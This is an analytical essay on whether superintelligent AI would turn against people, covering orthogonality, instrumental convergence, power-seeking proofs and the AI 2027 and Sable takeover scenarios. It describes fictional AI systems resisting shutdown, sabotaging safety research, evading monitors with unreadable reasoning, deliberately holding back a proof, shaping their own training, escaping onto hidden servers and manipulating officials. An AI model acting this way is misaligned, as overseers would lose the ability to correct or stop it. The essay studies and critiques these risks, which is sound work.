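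Newport is right that nobody can point to a design for a superintelligence. But AI developers often find out what a system can do only after training it, so the lack of a design is weaker evidence against superintelligence than it would be against a proposed bridge. Ord gives some support to Newport's doubt about scale. He notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that even unlimited computing power might not help where answers can't be checked. The age of Good's idea proves nothing, because no machine did any AI research in 1965 and machines now do some of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell addresses whether superintelligence is possible at all in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

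A longer dispute began on September 20, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but explained why he doubted the scenarios. He argued that believers treat intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

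Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be smarter than people. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

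Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022, the critic Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to get past such blunders. Pinker answered, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that even enormous training sets could not fully make up for the lack of a model of the world. Pinker's doubt proved wrong: GPT-4 could do the sum, and four years later an OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes. He had added, however, that success would not show that these models were approaching general intelligence, and a list of failed predictions cannot refute that claim. It also can't show how far the trend will continue, as the population model of 1960 illustrates.

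Alexander cites research on animals to answer the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and across species. Alexander says AI models show the pattern too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

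The comparison across AI generations proves less than Alexander suggests, because two things can rise together without being one ability, as vocabulary and shoe size do in growing children. But his argument requires only that the same investment in larger and better-trained models improves many skills at once, and the evidence for that is good. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. The profiles are uneven, as Pinker would expect, but if the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores equals less than half a year of progress at the recent rate.

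Russell had already given a simpler answer in 2019. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so people are not ahead on every dimension of intelligence. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. An AI system could likewise be worse than people at some things and still overpower them if it were better at the things that mattered.

Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gave him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". His point about observation has held up best. Ord agrees that even a perfect reasoner would have to perform experiments, and could not predict every chaotic system or win every unbalanced game. A computer can finish a proof on its own, but a new drug has to be tested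 in cells, animals and patients, who take months to respond. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI could run a chip factory, build capable robots or command an army.

But people also have to learn by experiment, and an AI system would not have to be all-knowing to get far ahead of them. It could read every published result, plan thousands of experiments at once and pay people to carry them out. The gain would depend on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting, and Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here too. Instant thought would make a research project ten times as fast if a tenth of it consists of waiting for cells to grow or metal to cool, but only twice as fast if half of it does.

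## Why would a superintelligence act against people?

A system able to overpower humanity would still need a reason to do so. People could wipe out most large animals, but they have exterminated some, protected others and ignored the rest, depending on what they wanted. A superintelligence's treatment of people would likewise depend on its goals.

The case for expecting conflict is that a system can be highly intelligent without having good goals, that power helps with almost any goal, and that developers cannot reliably give a trained system the goal they intend. A "goal" here is just the result that a system's choices steer toward, as a chess program's moves steer toward checkmate.

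### Intelligence without good goals

The argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal (perpendicular) axes, where nearly every point is a possible mind.

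Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates the thesis with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his own pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

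Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to challenge the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that it ought to be kind. He accepts that moral truths may exist and that fully grasping them might move anyone to act on them, but argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that requires.

The orthogonality thesis, including the narrower version defended in Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, is about which agents can exist, not which are likely to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a bolder one, that hostile goals are likely. Bostrom himself went beyond the modest claim. He thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when it was natural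 to imagine programmers writing a goal by hand, but it is much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

### The paperclip maximizer

The second step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five, and his most famous example is the best way to understand them. It imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He had described it earlier in a 2003 paper, which Michael Shermer quotes in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017).

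A superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't make any when it is off. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence would help it plan, and better technology would let it make more paperclips from each ton of steel. It also needs resources, and more matter and energy would always be useful. People matter to this system because they might switch it off and because their bodies, cities and farmland contain material it could use.

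While the system was weak, its best strategy might be to serve its owners well. Once it expected to make more paperclips by getting rid of people than by cooperating with them, its behavior would change immediately, even though its goal had stayed the same. Bostrom concludes that it is not safe to rely on a system's good conduct if the system has only instrumental reasons for it.

The example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips was meant to show that a goal can be dangerous to people without mentioning them. The goal is deliberately silly so that readers cannot attribute the danger to malice, and counting grains of sand would have served just as well. The example gives no reason to think that anyone will build a system with such a goal.

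A system told to make a limited number of paperclips could still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers one told to make 32. It might be 99 percent sure that it had made 32 good ones, and further checks could raise that to 99.9 percent, then 99.99. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the system has no other goal and checking carries no penalty, it will go on acquiring resources to run more checks.

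Instrumental convergence is strongest for a system with an open-ended goal, few other concerns and no rivals of similar power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning its own mind would only delay the milk. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that has such rivals or lacks the technology to expand easily.

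### Grown rather than designed

No sane developer would choose the paperclip goal, so the third step depends on showing how a bad goal could arise by accident. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something that only resembles what they want. One simple agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were later plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

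Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the second kind of failure. They stress that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training starts with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts those numbers toward the desired behavior. Developers can see the behavior improve, but they do not write, and mostly do not understand, the mechanism that produces it. A counterargument from AI Impacts is that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding how they work.

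The book's main analogy, in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For," is with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people tastes and urges that used to have that result rather than an overriding wish for descendants. An alien who knew that human taste buds had evolved to find energy-rich food might have expected people to love bear fat with honey and salt, but people prefer ice cream. They also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and contraception, which separates sex from reproduction.

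The argument is that training rewards behavior, and many different inner drives could produce the same good behavior. Nobody can see which drives a system has. As it becomes far more capable, it gains options it never had in training, and those drives then lead to different results. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have "strange and alien preferences", and think it very unlikely that living, free people would be the best way to satisfy them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, they write that the system would most likely consume the Earth for resources. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty, and that they mean it the way someone would shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison.

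The analogy has drawn several objections. Falk Lieder, commenting on a review of the book, argues that the taste for ice cream was predictable. He may be right, but what a process produces can still differ from what it selects for, and someone would have to predict the difference in time. Quintin Pope raises a more serious objection. As a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains, evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through genes that guide how a brain learns, whereas developers adjust the whole AI system directly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests that training is more like breeding than like natural selection. Breeders have produced reliably friendly dogs, but they never had to deal with dogs more intelligent than themselves.

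The economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Its title suggests that the argument proves too much, since human descendants will also come to want things that nobody today can predict. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider such changes minor. They could reply that future people will at least inherit human brains, but that assumes brains matter much more than culture.

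### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker has long argued that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation. In a 2015 essay, which Torres (2017) quotes at length in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, he accused pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He described intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In a 2019 essay, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals such as primates and that intelligence does not produce it.

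Pinker's objection is a good one to many films but a weaker one to Bostrom, because Pinker's account of intelligence is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Both think that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. The system in Bostrom's example seeks control because control helps it make paperclips, not because it enjoys being in charge.

Pinker's point still has some force. If goals come from outside, developers can try to supply harmless ones, and much existing software does difficult work without getting in anyone's way. Whether this will continue depends on how well training instills the intended goals.

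Shermer adds that a machine would need emotions to want anything. Torres answers with the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to hit its target. Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that an AI that wanted things would face rewards and punishments, including punishments from people. Those punishments would restrain it only while people could impose them.

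### Two meanings of intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) contends that the standard argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, meaning all the abilities people have, but to a greater degree, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that someone has already set.

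Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game and realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can realize this couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine more intelligent than people in every way would not do the same.

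Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have all these thoughts but would judge them by the goal it already had. Suppose the paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then accept. But a machine that switched because ecosystems are worthier would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer.

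This reply fixes the flaw in the logic, but largely by definition. It describes what a mind with one fixed final goal would do and leaves open whether real systems will have such minds. Häggström says that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and AI trained on human writing could be just as unsettled. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also disputes the claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals.

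Häggström leaves open whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone's goals are. If there are, and understanding them is enough to motivate any mind, a superintelligence might reform itself, but that might not save humanity. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments favor human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though it might not need to harm anyone to bring it about.

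### How much power would it seek?

Gallow and Thorstad accept that power is useful but doubt that this tells us much about what a superintelligence would do. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

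1. Power would help many kinds of agents achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agents will pursue power.
3. Many kinds of agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Bostrom argues for the first claim and infers the second from it. A takeover requires something like the third.

Gallow tests the inference with mathematics. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are random. Every way the world might turn out, W, gets a random score D(W) for how well it would satisfy her, and the scores are independent of each other. The value of an act A is then

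value of A = sum over all W of P(W if Sia does A) × D(W)

If we know only that Sia, a hypothetical superintelligence, is rational, then for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. We therefore have no more reason to expect her to attempt conquest than to take up gardening.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many situations she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted. She also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one after another, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she will pass up the first one nine times out of ten.

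But a bias toward having more choices is not the same as a preference for survival. If a safe option ended the game, while Russian roulette gave survivors another turn, the bias would favor roulette. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". When people pick a number up to a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

Gallow's model has a weakness. It scores each possible world independently, so how much Sia likes a world with a thousand paperclips has no bearing on how much she would like one with a thousand and one. Real goals usually value similar worlds similarly. Comparing acts two at a time can also hide a common first step. Suppose there are a hundred rooms, ninety-nine of them behind the same locked door. Any two rooms are equally likely to be Sia's favorite, but there is a 99% chance that she will need the key. Gallow's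 result about keeping options open captures part of this. It is still disputed whether power over people is useful for most goals in the way the key is useful for reaching most rooms. Gallow doubts it, partly because a world without other agents might leave Sia with fewer choices to make.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a more general result in 2021. Thorstad presents their definition of power as

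Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where s is the agent's present state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from now on if it acted as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E takes the average over the different rewards the agent might care about. In words, a state gives an agent power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

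The next step in the proof is to count cases. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and go to room A or room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With more rooms, staying on would be better in a larger share of cases.

Thorstad objects that training does not assign values at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reorderings of those preferences would make him a criminal, but that does not mean he nearly became one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can only count sheep. By the same counting method, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. If they would, the danger is easy to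 fix, but if a sensible agent would not, because it would see that those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behavior.

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the convergence claim but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc says pessimists must show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best option overall is to seek power even if doing so destroys humanity. A father, for example, needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always better for him. Cappelen and colleagues, whom Svarc criticizes, concede that AI systems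 might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity.

These criticisms succeed against arguments that derive disaster from rationality alone, but they do not show that a superintelligence would be safe. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about things besides money, and whether an AI system would care about those things depends on its training.

### Would it learn human values from human text?

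The best reason for optimism is that today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from people who reward helpful and considerate answers. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumors so that it can test many drugs at once. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He argues that nobody has to write human values into such a system as a formula, because it already understands what people mean by their requests. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer.

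Svarc adds that the published examples of goal misgeneralization are weak evidence of catastrophe. Researchers said they had deliberately built many of the examples in one well-known collection. In one example, a language model asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum, even though it already had all the numbers.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes an AI more likely to care about what people value, but say it "doesn't help much." They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their spelling, which improves the monkeys' chances astronomically but still leaves them no real hope. An AI system learns words such as "kindness" because they help it predict text. That doesn't mean it will aim for what people mean by kindness, just as a con artist can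 understand honesty very well without being honest.

Neither side's example settles much. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could give the right answer, but a system with bad goals might have given the same one. The monkeys type at random, while training steadily pushes a system toward behavior that people approve of. Tests of how models act when they could gain by misbehaving are better evidence than either example.

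The two sides also disagree about how closely a superintelligence's values would have to match human values. Torres compares human values to a phone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry. He thinks a system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about people losing power, or so much about something else that it outweighed their loss.

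Some errors in a system's values are probably harmless and others harmful, so the percentage of values it gets right means little without knowing which ones it gets wrong. Roughly human values would not guarantee safety either. Every dictator had a human brain and upbringing, and a superintelligence might face fewer obstacles than any of them did.

### Which steps carry the weight

| Step | Kind of claim | Does the conclusion need it? |
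|---|---|---|
| A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal | Logical possibility | Only in a weak form: some such systems could have goals that conflict with human interests |
| Survival, resources and stable goals help with many final goals | Largely logical for an agent that plans ahead, but how much they help depends on its situation | Yes, unless the system values power or harm for its own sake |
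| Training will give powerful systems goals that their makers did not intend | Empirical guess | Yes |
| Those goals will outweigh any concern for people strongly enough for a system to disempower them | Empirical guess | Yes |

The third step is easy to believe in a mild form, since no training method is perfect, but mild errors may do no harm. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth step, and philosophy cannot settle it. A paperclip maximizer could be possible but unlikely, and an argument that random desires do not favor conquest is weak evidence about desires that come from training.

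The table applies to a system that deliberately acts against people. A gradual takeover would not need all four steps, because people could lose their influence even if no system sought power.

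## How could software take power from people and governments?

Suppose a highly capable AI system has goals that conflict with people's. It starts as software on computers that a company owns and can switch off. To take over, it would have to use its intelligence to gain control of money, machines and people, or wait for people to hand over that control.

### The means

An AI system would need more than intelligence to take power. Sienicki and Sienicki list the other conditions for a catastrophe that an AI system causes on its own: autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic skill and weak safeguards. A highly intelligent system that could only answer questions about chess, with no other access to the outside world, would not threaten any government.

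One advantage of software is that its owner can copy it. A company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the same model at once, which it cannot do with its best engineer, and each copy may work much faster than a person. The bottlenecks that slow down AI research would limit this advantage too.

Software could also earn money through freelance work, trading or fraud, and spend it on computing power and human labor. Many of the people helping it wouldn't have to know whom they were working for, since plenty of people already take instructions from managers they have never met. Others might help knowingly, for pay, out of conviction or because they had grown fond of it. Control of computers would give it information and ways to hide what it was doing.

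An AI system trying to take power would benefit most from a position that people had given it. A system that runs a company's security, advises ministers or plans an army's supplies already has power that it obtained legally.

### The race ending of AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three coauthors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "slowdown" ending people keep control. The "race" ending goes like this:

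1. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In February 2027 China steals one of them, Agent-2, and the rivalry between the two countries becomes an arms race.
2. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which programs better than any person. It reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer read its thoughts.
3. By September a new model, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest. It has ended up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.
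4. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
5. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.
6. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company, and then to senior officials and military leaders. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control.
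7. During 2028 the American and Chinese systems each convince their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI direct new factories, whose robots build more factories. In 2029 a peace deal replaces the two systems with a joint one that secretly serves the goals of both.
8. In 2030 the joint system no longer needs people, and it kills them.

If takeover means gaining control that people cannot win back, it happens by the end of 2027 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, more than two years before any violence. The project itself uses the heading "Takeover" for the events of 2030.

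Much depends on Agent-4's goals, which are the least supported part of the scenario. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also said that the story has alignment fail probably just because that was the team's median view when it began. The group built numerical models of how fast AI would improve, but it had nothing comparable for alignment.

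The story also depends on Agent-4 giving a more capable system the goals it intends, which its makers could not do. Lifland answers that Agent-4 puts in perhaps a thousand times as much thinking as the human researchers did, and that passing on goals a system already has may be easier than instilling different ones. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system called Agent-5 gains political influence by giving excellent advice, trading favors and arranging reassuring evidence. The AI Futures Project holds that its plan would still work if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The leaders of OpenBrain, the company that built it, want to believe that their system is safe, and they are afraid of falling behind China.

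The scenario's rapid factory growth is harder to believe. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, while the scenario's robot economy would double in about one. The scenario supports this partly by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't produce the machine tools, power supply and chips needed for another car factory. The scenario relies on superintelligent management to make factories reproduce themselves that quickly.

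People have many chances to stop the race. OpenBrain could have kept its models reasoning in readable English, which Kokotajlo and his coauthors agree would have made misalignment much easier to notice. Its safety team asks it to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, and the committee would have done so if two members had changed their votes. China seeks an arms-control agreement in August and in November offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses both times. Even in December an open coup would be risky for Agent-5, because people could probably still shut it down.

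In the slowdown ending, the vote goes differently and OpenBrain then moves to a safer kind of AI. This ending also requires some luck. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics believable.

### How the dates have moved

The year in the title was never a firm prediction. When the writing began, Kokotajlo thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive before 2027 as after it. By publication, this median date had moved to 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* later reported that Kokotajlo and his coauthors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. According to Lifland, journalists had been attributing his own, later dates to Kokotajlo, whose median for human-level AI had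 moved to about 2030.

The forecast dates moved closer again in 2026. The team now focuses on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly more.

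A simple calculation in the later update shows where such dates come from. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Counted from summer 2026, that gives spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. If *u* were only 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give more than three and a half years. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

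The team also checked the scenario against events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the story. The team had expected China to merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown on the survey measure the team chose.

This is a respectable record for a forecast of technical progress, but it covers only the beginning of the scenario. Kokotajlo and his coauthors warned from the start that everything after 2026 was much less grounded. The grading does not test whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, or whether a committee would vote to keep it.

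### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in the middle of their book. Its AI breaks the law repeatedly from early on, and it starts gathering power long before it is a superintelligence. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the plot chapter by chapter.

A company named Galvanic tests its new model, Sable, by running it overnight on 200,000 processors to solve hard mathematics problems. In sixteen hours, Sable does as much thinking as a person could do in about 14,000 years. Its way of thinking changes so much that it does not set off Galvanic's alarms, which were built for earlier patterns of thought. Training has given Sable a drive to gain knowledge and use resources well, and it concludes that it could do more of both by escaping Galvanic's control.

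Sable knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, so it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back, because a proof would attract attention.

Galvanic is pleased with the results, trains Sable on them and rents it out to large companies. The copies start to coordinate. They steal the model, set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors and secretly replace the smaller version that Galvanic is about to release to the public. Sable gets money from theft and from freelance jobs, attending the interviews as an AI-generated video of a person. It befriends lonely people, recruits go-betweens and sabotages rival AI projects.

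Sable then causes a pandemic through a researcher who believes he is making something beneficial. People need Sable to design treatments, so they devote every processor they can find to running it. They also accept robots to replace the workers who have died. Sable doesn't understand its own mind well enough to make itself superintelligent until three years after it left the laboratory.

Galvanic had the best chance to stop this, on the first morning. It could have refused to train on reasoning it could not read, or kept Sable off customers' networks until it could read that reasoning. Better security might have prevented the model's theft, and a supplier might have asked who was using the 2,000 processors. The page *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* on the book's website suggests that governments could require laboratories that make DNA to screen for known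 dangers, and could greatly improve internet security. It adds that extra time would help only if people used it to change course.

The weakest part of the story is how long Sable stays hidden. It commits crimes all over the world for months, and any of them could go wrong. If it carried out a hundred operations, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In Sable's favor, investigators who uncovered a fraud would probably look for a human criminal.

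Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction, and the details as one illustration among many. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, though they could have had Sable become superintelligent almost at once.

### Escape or stay?

Agent-4 never leaves OpenBrain's data centers, while Sable copies itself out as soon as it can. Lifland defends staying. Most of the world's best chips belong to a few companies, so an escaped system would soon fall behind the systems still running there. Sable's secret base, for example, has 1 percent of the processors Sable used on its first night. People could also discover an escaped system and unite against it. A system that stays might gain influence over the company and then the government.

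Escape makes more sense than staying for a system that expects its owners to replace it soon and cannot shape its replacement. Sable does both, because its copies go on working for paying customers after the theft. Guarding against escape is therefore not enough, since a company could prevent every theft of its models and still lose control of them by taking their advice.

### Seizing power and being given it

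In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. Under her decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic disruption build up over a long period. Society can survive each harm alone, but together they weaken it until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and to the buildup of greenhouse gases from emissions that each seem minor.

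The accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse, but it does not require any AI system to seek power. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, they need people less, and people lose bargaining power. The losses can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that employ hardly anyone use their profits to influence the law.

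Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI system draft the national budget because its drafts are better than the staff's. The officials who know how to write a budget retire, and the ministry does not replace them. Ten years later, the minister can still reject a draft, but nobody at the ministry can write another one.

That ministry could hire and train people again, so it has not lost control for good. A whole country might find this harder, because if it went back to slower human officials, it would fall behind countries that kept using software.

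*AI 2027* combines the two routes. Agent-4 has a hidden plan, as in a decisive takeover, but it succeeds mostly because people hand over one responsibility after another. Measures against a sudden seizure, such as alarms and secure data centers, would do little against a purely gradual takeover, because every system might be working as its owner wished.

### Could people just switch it off?

People could often shut down an advanced model, because it needs large data centers, which are hard to hide and easy to disconnect. In *AI 2027*, officials and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency shutdown system in August 2027. Nobody uses it against Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and China is only two months behind.

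An off switch helps only if people know that something is wrong, and Sable's victims find out too late. People must also be able to reach every copy of the model, which is simple when it runs only in one company's buildings and much harder once thieves or customers have their own copies. Finally, they must be willing to do without it. If hospitals, payments and air defenses all ran on one system, switching it off could kill people within hours, and a government might hesitate even with good reason to suspect the system.

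The objection is therefore strong at first and weakens as people rely more on a system. People can partly control how much it weakens. For example, a hospital that practices working without its AI system one day a month keeps the option of doing without it, which other hospitals lose.

### Does it need a body?

Prime ministers and chief executives also do most of their work with words, giving instructions to the people who drive the trucks and fire the weapons. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 directs factory construction by talking to workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and the workers take the jobs willingly because the pay is excellent.

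A bodiless system would still depend on people to repair power lines, make chips and replace broken machines. In the two stories, Agent-5's successor waits until robots can keep it running, and Sable needs human workers for years. The lack of a body would not stop a system from gaining control, but it could keep the system dependent on people for longer. Whether it would harm them after that is a separate question. In a gradual takeover, the lack of a body hardly matters, since people would go on doing the physical work.

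### Would rival systems keep it in check?

Lifland now thinks *AI 2027* was wrong to give one company a clear lead. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024. Competitors then narrowed the gap, but changing the plot would have meant rewriting most of the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead begins with a four-way race in early 2027.

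A takeover would be harder in some ways if several competing companies had powerful AI systems. A government could switch suppliers, and one company's AI could look for signs that another's had gone wrong. Competition also spreads power among more people. But companies in a close race have less time for safety work, and governments may come to favor one supplier.

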